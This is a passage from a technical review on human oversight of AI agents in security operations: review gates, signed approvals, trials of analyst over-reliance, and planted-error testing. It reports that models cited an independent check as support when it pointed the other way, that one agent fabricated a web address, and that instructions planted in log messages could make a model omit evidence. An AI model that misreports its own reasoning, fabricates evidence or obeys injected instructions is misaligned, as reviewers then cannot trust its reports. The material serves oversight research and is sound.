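
Zhang's remedy, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification (CAV), works as follows:

1. Software counts the detectors' answers equally and ignores their stated confidence, since a corrupted detector controls that figure.
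2. It compares the connection with known examples, using the raw traffic measurements instead of the detectors' answers. For a connection x and a type y, the trust score is

   T(x, y) = (distance to the nearest example of any other type) / (distance to the nearest example of y)

A trust score above 1 means that x is closer to known examples of y than to those of any other type. If the detectors conflict enough, or the trust score doesn't support their leading answer, the software marks the case for closer examination. Otherwise it accepts the answer without calling a model. For a marked case, the rule-based version picks whichever of the two leading candidates has the higher trust score, provided that the score is above 1, and abstains if neither qualifies. In the model-based version, a language model receives the detectors' answers and the trust scores and decides.

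These are the accuracies when the same detectors stayed corrupted throughout a batch, with Qwen2.5-7B as the model:

| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Model without CAV | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| CAV, rule-based | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| CAV, model-based | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Trust score as a fifth voter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
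| Trust score alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When one or two corrupted detectors caused the models without CAV to err, the models abstained more often than they gave the corrupted answer. With three, they gave the corrupted answer about half the time, and they cited the number of agreeing tools in 95% of their explanations for doing so. They cited conflict in 94% of their explanations for abstaining, even when three of the four detectors agreed. Raising the confidence of a single wrong detector made the models abstain more but didn't lead them to adopt its answer.

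The rule matched or outperformed Qwen until three detectors were corrupted. Even then, Qwen's advantage was statistically clear only when the corrupted detectors varied from case to case (0.88 versus 0.80). The rule is also cheaper and gives the same answer every time.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to how they had used the evidence. In an earlier version of CAV with more information in the prompt, models adopted the corrupted answer in 307 cases. The trust score favoured the correct type in all 307, yet in 88% of the explanations the models cited it as support for the wrong one. In one, the model claimed that the "nearest-neighbour check supports Benign over DDoS" when the check favoured DDoS, a flood of traffic from many machines. Seeing an independent check cited by name would probably have reassured a reviewer. Software should print the result in words, such as "supports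 DDoS", and compare the model's explanation with it.

The earlier version also weighted each detector by its estimated reliability. This backfired because the estimate depended partly on how often detectors agreed, so two detectors corrupted in the same way looked highly reliable.

In the last row of the table, the trust score alone was never wrong. Any method that relied on it was bound to do well, which limits what the study can show about CAV. Zhang therefore mislabelled 5% to 30% of the known examples, which cut the accuracy of the trust score alone to between 0.90 and 0.59. With no more than one corrupted detector, CAV then made roughly as many errors as the trust score, while using the score as a fifth voter kept accuracy at 0.98 or higher. With two or more corrupted detectors, CAV was still ahead. The better method therefore depends on whether the team has more reason to doubt its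 detectors or its trust score.

The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may weigh evidence better. The corruption was artificial. The check also shared its raw measurements with three of the detectors, so an attacker who disguised the traffic itself could mislead all of them at once.

### What a confidence threshold may decide

A team may send a case to a person because confidence is low, but it must not close a case on high confidence alone, since wrongly closing an alert is the worse mistake.

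Closing an alert without review makes sense only if pM < R, where p is the probability that the alert is an attack, M is the cost of missing an attack and R is the cost of reviewing the alert. Suppose a review costs $50 and a missed attack costs $500,000. Then p has to be below 1 in 10,000, so the agent would need to be more than 99.99% confident that the alert is not an attack, and that confidence would have to be accurate. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of missed attacks was that low, a team would have to check about 30,000 such closures and find no missed attacks. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) also warns that thresholds set on uncalibrated scores may not match the actual risk.

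Training can accidentally build in a much looser threshold. Canale rewarded a small model with +1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack. Sending a false alarm to review earned 0, and sending an attack to review earned +0.5. Under those rewards, closing an alert has a higher expected reward than sending it to review whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%. In all six training runs, the model then closed more attacks of types it had not seen. Canale suspects the rewards caused this but could not test this directly.

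The fine-tuned models in that study also gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, because every training example had used that figure. A rule that required at least 0.9 to close an alert therefore never prevented a closure. After one pass through the training data, the model missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. After two passes it missed none, but its stated confidence was still 0.9 for every answer.

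Before the model gave any answer, a rule sent alerts with a high risk score, or with rare and severe signals, straight to analysts. In three simulated runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts this way. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, but in three new runs it lost 4 of 23, so the cases left to the model still needed checking.

AIDA's Judge also bases its decision on the evidence, without applying a threshold to the stated confidence. For FS-07, a matching job log could justify closing the case, with any approval the company requires, but a claim that the activity is "99% likely to be a backup" could not.

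## Placing human approval and making the review effective

If high confidence isn't enough to close a case, a person has to decide, and the process needs a fixed point for that decision. This point, called a review gate, blocks a finding or action until somebody approves it. Software can guarantee that somebody clicked "approve", but it can't guarantee that they checked anything first.

### Four places for a gate

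| Gate | What the reviewer must see | What may pass automatically | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a finding enters the case record | The claim, the cited records and the result of any refutation test | Copied values that passed a field comparison, marked as not yet reviewed | Little, if the investigation can continue with drafts |
| Before closing an alert | Evidence that the activity was harmless, and what the searches covered | Alerts that match a written rule, such as one for approved backup jobs | The queue grows, and real attacks wait in it |
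| Before a disruptive action | The claims that justify it, what it will interrupt and how to undo it | Narrow actions that somebody can quickly reverse | The attacker keeps their access |
| Before a report leaves the organisation | The final text next to the approved findings, including the gaps | Tables that ordinary code fills in from approved findings | Customers react later, and legal deadlines may pass |

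The first gate matters because colleagues tend to treat whatever is in the case record as established. The agent may also read its own earlier findings and build on them. If claim 5 enters the FS-07 record as "theft of backups", every later search starts from that assumption.

At the second gate, a reviewer should require more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, as AIDA's Judge does. Few teams can review every closure, so most will need written rules for routine cases and human review of a random sample of the rest. For FS-07, the refutation test for claim 5 could be one such rule, closing the alert if an approved backup job explains the transfer.

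Practitioners disagree most about the third gate. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in or run SOCs. One analyst argued that acting late is riskier than acting mistakenly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automated responses were too risky, and a manager worried that an agent might isolate a critical server.

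Both sides have a point, because the harm from a delay or a mistake depends on the action. Locking one employee's account for a night does little harm, but locking svc-backup could stop every backup in the company. If the 2.1 GB left FS-07 at a steady rate between 02:14 and 06:00, another 0.2 GB would have left during a twenty-minute review. Disconnecting the server by mistake would stop everyone who uses its files. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent block 203.0.113.10 immediately, which would interrupt one backup job at worst, and to require approval for disconnecting the server. Because time is short, the reviewer should first check the claims that the proposed action depends on.

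A team can also avoid the third gate by giving the agent no way to act. The university SOC in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* limited its agent to a fixed set of read-only searches, so a failed run wasted an investigation but changed nothing on the network.

### Valhuntir: staged findings and signed approval

Valhuntir is an open-source platform in which a language model directs forensic tools and a human examiner decides which findings count. SANS uses it in the labs of an incident-response course. According to AppliedIR's *User Guide*, the documentation from the project behind the platform, a finding takes this route:

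1. The examiner registers each evidence file, and the software saves its SHA-256 hash.
2. The model shows the examiner the actual log entry, not a summary, and asks for approval in the conversation.
3. The model submits the finding. It has to include an observation, an interpretation, a confidence level with a reason, and the identifiers of the tool calls behind it.
4. The software looks for those identifiers in its logs. It rejects a finding that has no trail and saves the others as drafts.
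5. The examiner reads the draft in a browser or terminal and can edit, reject or approve it.
6. The examiner enters a password, and the software signs the approved text.
7. The report generator uses only approved findings.

The lookup in step 4, like the one in *mulder*, confirms only that a tool call happened. It also has an exception for findings that rest on commands the model lists itself, which AppliedIR labels "self-reported". An examiner should rerun those commands, because no independent log shows that the model ran them.

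The approval in step 2 is only a convention, but the software enforces the approval in steps 5 and 6. AppliedIR's *Security Model*, written when the platform was called AIIR, explains that the AI model has no tool for approving findings. The terminal command reads the password directly from the keyboard, so a script can't supply it. The browser proves that it has the password without sending it.

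Other safeguards in the same platform are much weaker. AppliedIR's *MCP Reference* marks some actions "CONFIRM", such as importing another examiner's findings, but the tool's description only advises the model to ask first. A smaller version, Valhuntir Lite, has no enforced gate. The model there can ignore the forensic rules it receives, according to the project's introduction, AppliedIR's *Valhuntir*. Anyone judging a product with "human approval" should check whether code or a prompt enforces it.

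#### What the signature proves

The signature is an HMAC, a short code computed from a text and a secret key. Valhuntir derives the key from the examiner's password, signs the observation and the interpretation, and stores the signatures outside the case folder. If someone changes either text after approval, the signature no longer matches. Valhuntir also computes a SHA-256 hash of each finding when the model submits it, and checks it at approval and during later verification.

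A valid signature therefore shows that someone who knew the password approved exactly this text, but not who typed the password, whether they opened the evidence or whether the finding is true. One command can approve several findings, and a single keypress in the browser marks a finding as approved. These shortcuts save time but make it easy to approve a finding without reading it.

The signature also covers both the observation and the interpretation. Suppose a draft about FS-07 gives the logon record for claim 1 as its observation and "an attacker used the account" as its interpretation. An examiner who checks only the record and approves the draft has also approved the interpretation. Deleting the interpretation or submitting it as a separate finding would be safer.

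Full verification requires the examiner's password, so an outside auditor can't do it alone. A public-key signature, which anyone can check without a secret, would solve this. The report generator runs a simpler comparison without the password. If it finds a mismatch, it adds an alert to the report instead of blocking the report.

After these steps, a language model writes the report's narrative from the approved findings. The signatures don't cover that narrative, so somebody has to compare it with the findings before the report leaves the organisation.

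AppliedIR describes Valhuntir as a public beta that is not ready for real case data and is not designed to withstand a malicious AI. The *User Guide* warns that a model told only to "Find Evil" will probably hallucinate. AppliedIR's *Architecture* says it is essential that people read the actual evidence, because an intruder can plant instructions for the model in a file name or log message. A model manipulated this way could omit evidence the reviewer needs from its summary.

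### Microsoft's trial of its phishing triage agent

The most direct evidence on how well analysts review an agent's verdicts comes from Microsoft, which sells the agent in question. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 outside security analysts sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. He assigned them at random to three groups:

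- **Control (52 analysts):** the emails came in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware (56):** the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious came first, and the analysts saw its verdicts and short explanations.
- **Blind (59):** the emails came in the same kind of order as for the Aware group, but the analysts didn't know that an agent had sorted them and saw no verdicts.

Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some by reversing the agent's verdict on an email and attaching a plausible explanation for the wrong verdict. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Every queue contained one email with a wrong "malicious" verdict and one with a wrong "not malicious" verdict.

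Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and recognising a malicious email earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless one.

These are the shares of emails that the analysts misjudged:

| Agent's verdict | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
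| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| "Not malicious", correct | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |

The first row shows over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong answer from the system that the analyst would have caught alone. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts in the Aware group and 9 of 52 in the Control group. A rough 95% interval for the difference is 12 to 46 percentage points.

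Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, partly because the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails. But the trial was too small to rule out a large effect in the second row, where the difference was not significant and its interval runs from about −13 to +25 points.

The order of the emails may also explain part of the first result. In the Aware group, the wrongly cleared email came after the flagged ones, among 19 harmless emails, while the Control group saw it at a random point. Analysts may have become less careful as they read one harmless email after another. The Blind group could help separate the two effects, but Bono's comparison of wrong verdicts covers only the Aware and Control groups.

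#### Productivity and the case for skipping benign verdicts

Bono measured productivity as malicious emails correctly identified per minute of an analyst's time. With an agent that made no mistakes and about 12% malicious emails, the Aware group identified 6.5 times as many per minute as the Control group. It identified 3.1 times as many in a less favourable scenario, where 20% of emails were malicious, the agent found 80% of them, and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were correct.

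Both figures assume that analysts never look at emails the agent cleared. In both scenarios, about 83% of the gain came from leaving those emails out, and only 17% from the verdicts and explanations. The two rates are

without the agent: p × r / t

with the agent: π × a / u

where p is the share of all emails that are malicious and r is the share of those that unaided analysts catch. For the flagged emails, π is the share that are malicious and a is the share of those that analysts confirm. The average times per email are t and u. The second formula has no term for malicious emails that the agent wrongly cleared. An agent that cleared half of all phishing emails could therefore be as "productive" as one that cleared none.

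Bono measured missed emails separately. When the agent found 80% of malicious emails, the Aware group caught 70% and the Control group caught 79%. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for experience.

Bono argues that analysts shouldn't review "not malicious" verdicts because they mostly agree with the agent, so the review takes a lot of time and adds little protection. He works for Microsoft, whose product already works this way, so the recommendation also supports his employer's design. He credits many colleagues there, although he does report the unfavourable 46%.

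The same result can support the opposite conclusion. Analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of the emails behind it, and unaided analysts caught 83%, so perhaps the team should keep the review and hide the verdict. The table applies the trial's rates to 100 malicious emails, 20 of which the agent wrongly clears:

| What analysts review | Caught among the 80 flagged | Caught among the 20 cleared | Total |
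|---|---|---|---|
| Only flagged emails | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| All emails, with every verdict shown | 70 | 11 | 81 |
| All emails, with "not malicious" verdicts hidden | 70 | 17 | 87 |

The last row assumes that hiding the verdict would restore the Control group's accuracy, which Bono did not test.

In the trial's queues, one in twenty cleared emails was malicious, so each of these extra catches would take about an hour of an analyst's time, with or without the verdict. (Bono's table labels the times as seconds, but they add up only if they are minutes.) Each catch would also come with about five false alarms if the verdict was visible and eight if it was hidden. Across twenty cleared emails, showing the verdict prevents about four false alarms and causes 0.29 additional misses. Hiding it is therefore worthwhile only if a missed email does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm.

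Reviewing only a sample of the cleared emails may be reasonable for phishing reports. But a wrongly closed intrusion alert can cost thousands of times as much as a review, so Bono's argument doesn't apply to cases like FS-07.

### Correcting an agent's draft

Reviewing a written report is harder than choosing between two verdicts, because the errors can be anywhere in the text. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied this at Google with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now very old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models.

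In the first experiment, analysts compared the original human summary of an incident with one written by the model. They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They found that the model's summary omitted important details in 35% of comparisons and contained factual errors in 42%. Some errors were easy to overlook. One summary stated that a support engineer had told a user to change their credentials, when the security analyst had recommended this to the engineer. Another included a fabricated statement that a project's owner was improving its security.

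In the second experiment, analysts wrote some summaries from scratch and edited the model's draft for others. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant. The analysts reported correcting at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts. Several found the checking tiring, and one said that fixing a draft with invented facts took longer than writing a new summary would have.

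Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original summaries, preferring the edited draft in 77% of 150 comparisons and the original in 11%. These preferences don't show whether the edited drafts were accurate, and nobody counted the errors that remained after editing. The edited drafts may have seemed more complete because they were longer, with a median of 345 characters against 264. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts may let invented details through, and suggest that a colleague regularly review a sample.

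One analyst in the study pointed out that writing the summary is a way to check whether the investigation has answered its original questions. A reviewer can keep that check by writing the sentence with the verdict and letting the agent draft the rest.

The field deployment in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* shows what happens when analysts can use a draft without having to rewrite it. Over about three months in 2026, six analysts at the university SOC used the agent on 108 real tickets. These are the shares of tickets on which they kept each part of its draft:

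| Part of the draft | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 91% |
| The verdict | 67% |
| The recommended action | 69% |

The analysts did not accept everything the agent produced. Most of their changes concerned its judgement, and they often had information it lacked. For example, the agent was uncertain about a type of network tunnel that looks suspicious but is common among students, and the analysts closed 15 alerts about these tunnels as harmless.

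A more worrying change appears on 26 tickets, where the analysts deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain. They may have resolved the uncertainty from experience, but a later reader can't tell there was any. An analyst who removes such a statement should add the reason, for example that students often run these tunnels.

The analysts became much more willing to use the agent once it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Only three tickets predate that change and 105 follow it, which is too few earlier tickets to measure how large the effect was. A screenshot helps a reviewer because the software captures it and the text-only model can't invent it. But like any citation, it can't show that the agent's conclusion is right.

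On one ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real one, and an analyst discovered the fabrication only by asking where the address came from. The researchers take this as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant, but it shows only that one analyst did on one ticket, and nobody looked for fabrications the analysts had missed. The researchers acknowledge that the agent's reasoning influenced the analysts, so the analysts were not independent judges of its accuracy.

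### Why reviewers stop checking

Practitioners in almost all of the interviews by Thurner and colleagues rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks of using language models, ahead of hallucination and data leaks. A few admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output, and blamed time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and wrong answers that sound logical. Some also felt less personally responsible when they shared a decision with a machine.

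One SOC manager described how teams come to skip reviews. The model works well for a while, and "at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" Then they skip it again, until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. The same manager had used a model that kept flagging nightly backup jobs as data theft because it lacked information about the company's routines. A team that sees many such false alarms might start dismissing alerts by habit and miss a real theft.

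These are opinions from people who volunteered to talk about language models, and Thurner and colleagues did not observe anyone at work. Still, the same habit may have appeared in the field deployment. By the end, one analyst no longer worked on tickets without the agent. The analysts sent it a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, although they may have checked others without asking it anything.

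### Whether citations help reviewers

None of these studies tested whether citations help a security analyst catch a wrong finding. The Aware group in Microsoft's trial received verdicts and explanations together, and every group had access to the emails. Google's analysts had the full incident record available when they corrected drafts. The field deployment measured how often analysts kept the agent's screenshots, not how often the screenshots revealed an error.

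Many of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted sources and reasoning so that they could verify an answer. Others doubted that these would help, because a model can cite unreliable sources or argue convincingly for a wrong conclusion. A list of citations could also make a report look so well supported that nobody opens the sources. In a study by Irons and colleagues, readers missed more errors with a model's explanations than with the source text. This gives some reason for concern, but the study involved members of the public and science articles.

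Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment that would help settle this. Junior and senior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model, and the researchers would vary whether the analysts saw reasoning, citations or confidence indicators. Until someone runs it, a team should require citations because they make checking possible, but it shouldn't assume that analysts will check them.

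### Three habits for reviewers

The reviewer reads the alert and the relevant records and writes down a provisional answer before opening the agent's verdict. If the two differ, the reviewer looks for the record that explains the difference. Microsoft's trial suggests that this would catch more wrong dismissals, although the trial compared analysts who saw verdicts with analysts who never did and didn't test this two-step procedure. The procedure takes longer, so it makes sense to reserve it for serious alerts, disruptive actions and samples of closed cases. The software also has to shuffle the queue, because a list that starts with the flagged alerts reveals the verdicts.

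**The reviewer should open the cited evidence instead of relying on its summary.** For claim 1, this is the logon record, and for claim 4, it is the query and the list of hosts it covered. The approval screen can make this easier by showing the evidence above the agent's interpretation. It can also log whether the reviewer opened each record, which would reveal approvals given without looking but wouldn't prove that the reviewer read what they opened.

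**Each approval should include a reason.** Someone reading the case a month later learns little from "Approved." A reason such as "The job log matches the transfer's time, destination and size" shows what the reviewer relied on, and it is hard to write without checking the evidence. None of the studies tested whether written reasons reduce errors, and busy reviewers may start to copy and paste them. Written reasons probably work best for the few decisions that matter most.

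### Sampling closed cases

A team that lets an agent close alerts needs to know how many of those closures are wrong. Suppose the agent closed 2,000 alerts last month, and a reviewer checks 300 of them at random and finds no errors. If a share q of all closures were wrong, the chance of finding none in 300 would be

(1 − q)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when q is about 1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence only that at most about 1% of the closures were wrong, or 20 of the 2,000. The exact limit is 18, because the sample is a sizeable part of the total. If the reviewer finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or 31 closures.

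The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong closure. If they miss 46% of them, like the analysts who saw the wrong verdict in Microsoft's trial, a clean sample of 300 allows for about 37 wrong closures. If they miss 17%, like the analysts without the agent, the same sample allows for about 24. Hiding the agent's verdict from reviewers therefore makes the sample more informative. Reviewers also shouldn't be able to guess the verdict, so the sample should include some alerts that the agent escalated.

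At ten minutes per alert, 300 reviews take 50 hours. A smaller team could spread them over several months, as long as nobody changes the agent's model, prompts or tools in the meantime. After such a change, the earlier reviews no longer show how well the current agent works.

The sample has to be random for the calculation to hold. A team may also want to check closures that involve important servers or are most likely to be wrong, such as those where the agent's searches returned nothing. It should count these separately, because including them would distort the estimate for all closures.

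When a reviewer finds that the agent wrongly closed an alert, the team should reopen the case and search for others with the same cause, because one error in the reviewed sample may mean dozens outside it. For example, if the agent closed an alert because a backup was due, without checking the job's log, the team should find every alert it closed for that reason.

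## Measuring what a checking procedure catches and misses

A team can estimate its agent's error rate by sampling closed cases, but if the reviewers don't recognise an error, the case counts as a correct closure. To find out what the reviewers miss, the team can plant known errors in reports on solved cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Software engineers test bug-finding tools in a similar way. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, keeps a collection of programs with known bugs, which engineers use to estimate which bugs a tool finds or misses and how often it flags sound code.

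### Planting errors in solved cases

1. The team picks solved cases, ideally ones where something outside the original investigation confirmed what happened. Two people check every claim, since a closed case can still contain a mistake.
2. Somebody who won't take part in the review alters some of the claims and writes down what is wrong with each.
3. The reviewers get the altered reports, with the evidence, tools and time they would have on an ordinary day. If they know it is a test, they will probably look harder than usual, so the result may be too good.
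4. The team records which claims the reviewers refuse, their reasons and the minutes they spend.

An altered value has to change everywhere it appears in the report. Otherwise, if an address is 10.4.8.32 in the finding but 10.4.8.22 in the timeline, a reviewer can spot the error without opening a log. A stated cause that the evidence doesn't support counts as an error even if it is true.

Suppose a team plants 50 errors among 150 supported claims, and its reviewers spend ten hours on the 200 claims. The numbers are invented:

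| Planted error | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented record | A record number that isn't in the SIEM | 10 of 10 |
| Altered digit | 10.4.8.32 instead of 10.4.8.22 | 9 of 10 |
| Wrong order | "The transfer began before the logon" | 6 of 10 |
| False absence | "No other host contacted 203.0.113.10", when one did | 4 of 10 |
| Unjustified cause | "Someone stole the password by phishing" | 5 of 10 |
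| All | | 34 of 50 |

The reviewers also refuse 12 of the 150 supported claims. The team can then work out four figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Errors caught / errors planted | 34 / 50 = 68% |
| False refusal rate | Supported claims refused / all supported claims | 12 / 150 = 8% |
| Precision of refusals | Errors caught / all refusals | 34 / 46 = 74% |
| Cost per error caught | Minutes spent / errors caught | 600 / 34 = about 18 minutes |

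Precision, the share of refusals that are correct, depends on how many errors the team planted. Here a quarter of the claims were wrong. If only 5% are wrong in real reports, 1,000 claims would include 50 wrong ones and 950 supported ones. The reviewers would catch 34 of the wrong claims and refuse 76 of the supported ones, so fewer than a third of their refusals would be correct. The catch rate and the false refusal rate would stay the same, provided that the real errors were of the same kinds and the reviewers worked equally carefully.

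The overall catch rate of 68% is less useful than the rates for each kind of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. One model caught about 70% of the statistical errors, but neither caught any case where the text reversed a trend in the data. Ten errors of each kind are too few for a precise figure, since catching 4 of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

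A refusal should count as a catch only if the reviewer gives the right reason. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, examined 1,309 cases in which a model had correctly called a design faulty. In 48 of them, a person confirmed that the fault the model described did not exist. A security reviewer who refuses claim 1 because "the account doesn't exist", when the error is in the address, would send the agent to fix the wrong thing.

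A checking procedure can also create extra work by refusing to certify valid claims. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested a strict program that traces numbers in AI-written papers back to their sources. The program certified only about half of the claims that people could trace, so people or another model would have to check the rest. When the program and the model Claude Opus 5.5 both accepted a claim, they were right in 51 of 52 cases.

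#### Looking for real errors as well

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. A team can check this by having an expert examine a sample of claims that its procedure has accepted. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) did this with 100 medical claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. The expert found five errors, none of which was an invention. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. A team would learn little about errors like these from a test that planted only invented records.

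The sample deliberately included claims that a second model had disputed, and 27.3% of those were wrong, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen claims. After correcting for this, an estimated 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 450 of 14,274. Checking disputed claims is therefore a good use of a reviewer's time.

### Including clean systems

The test needs to include clean systems, because an agent that reports an attack on every machine would never miss one. The team should count how many clean systems end up with at least one false finding. That number can be high even if the error rate per observation is low. If each clean server produces 20 suspicious-looking observations and the procedure wrongly confirms each with a probability of 2%, about a third of clean servers will have at least one false finding (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%, if the errors are independent).

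Clean test systems should contain harmless items that look malicious. The developer of *witness* ran an earlier forensic agent on a clean workstation with four such items. One looked like a rootkit but was a signed driver that incident responders use to copy a machine's memory. According to vinayvobbili, the agent used forensic tools to clear all four and confirmed nothing malicious. That is a good result, but it comes from one machine.

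An agent should get credit for finding nothing only if it examined the evidence. *Dataset Documentation* describes tests for another forensic agent, one of which allows a verdict of "no evil" only after the software has processed the relevant evidence, and only for that evidence. A second test supplies only captured network traffic and requires the software to block any claim that a program ran. The documentation says these small artificial cases test the agent's rules, not its accuracy on real evidence.

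### The accuracy run for *witness*

The developer of *witness*, the program that compares each claim with the cited field, has published a test with planted errors. It put 1,083 claims about two workstations, one clean and one compromised, through the same checks as an agent's claims. The evidence supported 519 of them. The other 564 contained 29 kinds of error, such as swapped digits in a process number, a name missing one character, and a parent's process number given as the process's own.

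*witness* accepted all 519 supported claims and refused all 564 unsupported ones. A separate reader took the values for the claims directly from the forensic tools' output, so that the test did not rely on the program's own records. If the program had misread a value when it created its records, that value would not have matched the one in the claim.

The 1,083 claims are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent claims would be, because the developer produced them by applying each kind of error to many records. Claims that called an internal address an outside attacker's server account for 168 of the 564 errors. If all 564 were independent, a perfect score would mean, with 95% confidence, that the program misses less than about 0.5% of such errors. If only the 29 kinds are independent, the limit rises to about 10%. Even that limit is optimistic, because the developer chose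 the kinds and could not have included an error that nobody had thought of.

The score also depends on what counts as supported. *witness* doesn't identify www.venetodns.trade as the attacker's server because the saved outputs lack evidence for it, although the developer's earlier agent reported it as confirmed. The omission is correct by the program's own standard, but the perfect score doesn't measure what the investigation loses as a result.

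Checking the reasons for refusals revealed 57 cases in which the program rightly refused a claim but logged the wrong reason. It reported that no process with a certain number existed, which was true, but the actual problem was that the cited record didn't contain that number. The developer has fixed this.

A separate set of 120 hostile inputs exposed seven defects, which have also since been fixed. In one, a line break in an evidence file's path created a false "Findings" heading in the final report, followed by findings the program had never accepted. A planted-error test should therefore cover the final report as well as the check itself.

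### The Find Evil! competition

The competition that *mulder* won provides some outside testing. When the competition launched in April 2026, SANS admitted that Protocol SIFT, the agent entrants had to build on, hallucinated more than its team would like. According to SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone*, each entry had to correct its own errors without human help, trace every finding to a specific artifact, file, offset or log entry, and explain its investigation as a narrative.

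Of 4,413 people who registered, enough finished to produce 291 submissions, and 123 of those met the entry requirements. Ninety working incident responders then produced 1,775 evaluations, or about 14 per finalist, in three rounds:

1. They ran the agents on case data. Documentation alone earned nothing.
2. They attacked the safeguards, for example by trying to make an agent alter the evidence.
3. They reran finalists on evidence that the teams had never seen and traced findings back to the raw data. Claims that a rerun couldn't reproduce did not count.

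The third round is the most valuable, because a team can tune an agent until it works perfectly on a familiar case. But neither of SANS's accounts of the results gives a catch rate, a false refusal rate or a count of accusations against clean systems. One judge reported that *mulder* had found 119 of 143 artifacts of compromise on a test disk (83%), but did not give the number of false findings.

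#### Was fabrication ruled out?

In its August announcement, SANS Institute wrote that "with fabrication effectively ruled out", judges could compare the entries on thoroughness. Its other account calls this a "solved-problem milestone". The checks and tests that the five winners' published descriptions mention support a narrower conclusion:

| Winner | Reported check or test | What could still get through |
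|---|---|---|
| *mulder* | Every finding must cite a real tool call | A false account of what the call returned |
| TRUDI | It searched for the clues in its briefing and rejected them | A wrong rejection, if the search couldn't have found them |
| Camel | It can trace findings to the exact script and command | A script that answers the wrong question |
| FindEvil | Code enforces read-only access; it found 98.6% of 552 test attacks | A false alarm on a clean system |
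| Protocol SIFT++ | It refused 14 of 14 attempts to alter evidence, and it reruns tools against its own findings | An error that the rerun repeats |

Read-only access protects the evidence but doesn't affect whether a finding is true, and tracing a finding to a command doesn't stop an agent from misreading the result.

Protocol SIFT++ confirmed a rootkit finding that it later withdrew. The finding was false, although nothing about it was fabricated. The same agent had perfect scores on M57, a public practice case, so a team shouldn't rely on good results from a single case.

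A fair summary of the results is that invented citations are now easy to block. SANS has some interest in a stronger claim, since it ran the competition and is distributing the winning entries with its own forensic platform.

### *mulder* on the NIST data-leakage case

The developer of *mulder* has published results that show what a citation check leaves behind. Three models each investigated a NIST practice case about leaked company data three times, with the same evidence, prompts and tools. The developer scored the reports against NIST's answer key, which has 20 items. These are the medians, with the ranges in brackets:

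| Model | Exact match | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% (45–50%) | 95% (90–95%) | 10% (5–10%) |
| Kimi K3 | 35% (35–50%) | 90% (80–95%) | 20% (20–25%) |
| GLM-5 | 20% (20–25%) | 75% (75–90%) | 20% (10–25%) |

An exact match means the report gives the precise fact in the key, such as a serial number, file name or time. Detection requires only that the agent found related evidence. A false positive is a claim that the key contradicts.

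With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent typically found evidence for 19 of the 20 items but gave the exact fact for only 9. *mulder* applies the same citation check to every finding, so the references were real in all of these runs. But a finding can cite a real tool call and still be incomplete or false. For example, a finding that "someone connected a USB drive" can cite a genuine list of devices but leave out the serial number that would identify the drive, or copy the serial number from the wrong line.

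The choice of model mattered more than the check. The developer tried nine other models and doesn't recommend any of them. Three of those never got more than 5% of the items exactly right, although the software applied the same rules to them.

The false-positive figure probably understates the errors, because it leaves out claims that the answer key doesn't cover. Some of those claims may be true. In a review of digital investigation, NIST says that examiners may not find all the evidence and that two examiners may find different parts of it. An answer key can have gaps for the same reason, so someone has to check the extra claims against the evidence before counting them as correct or as errors.

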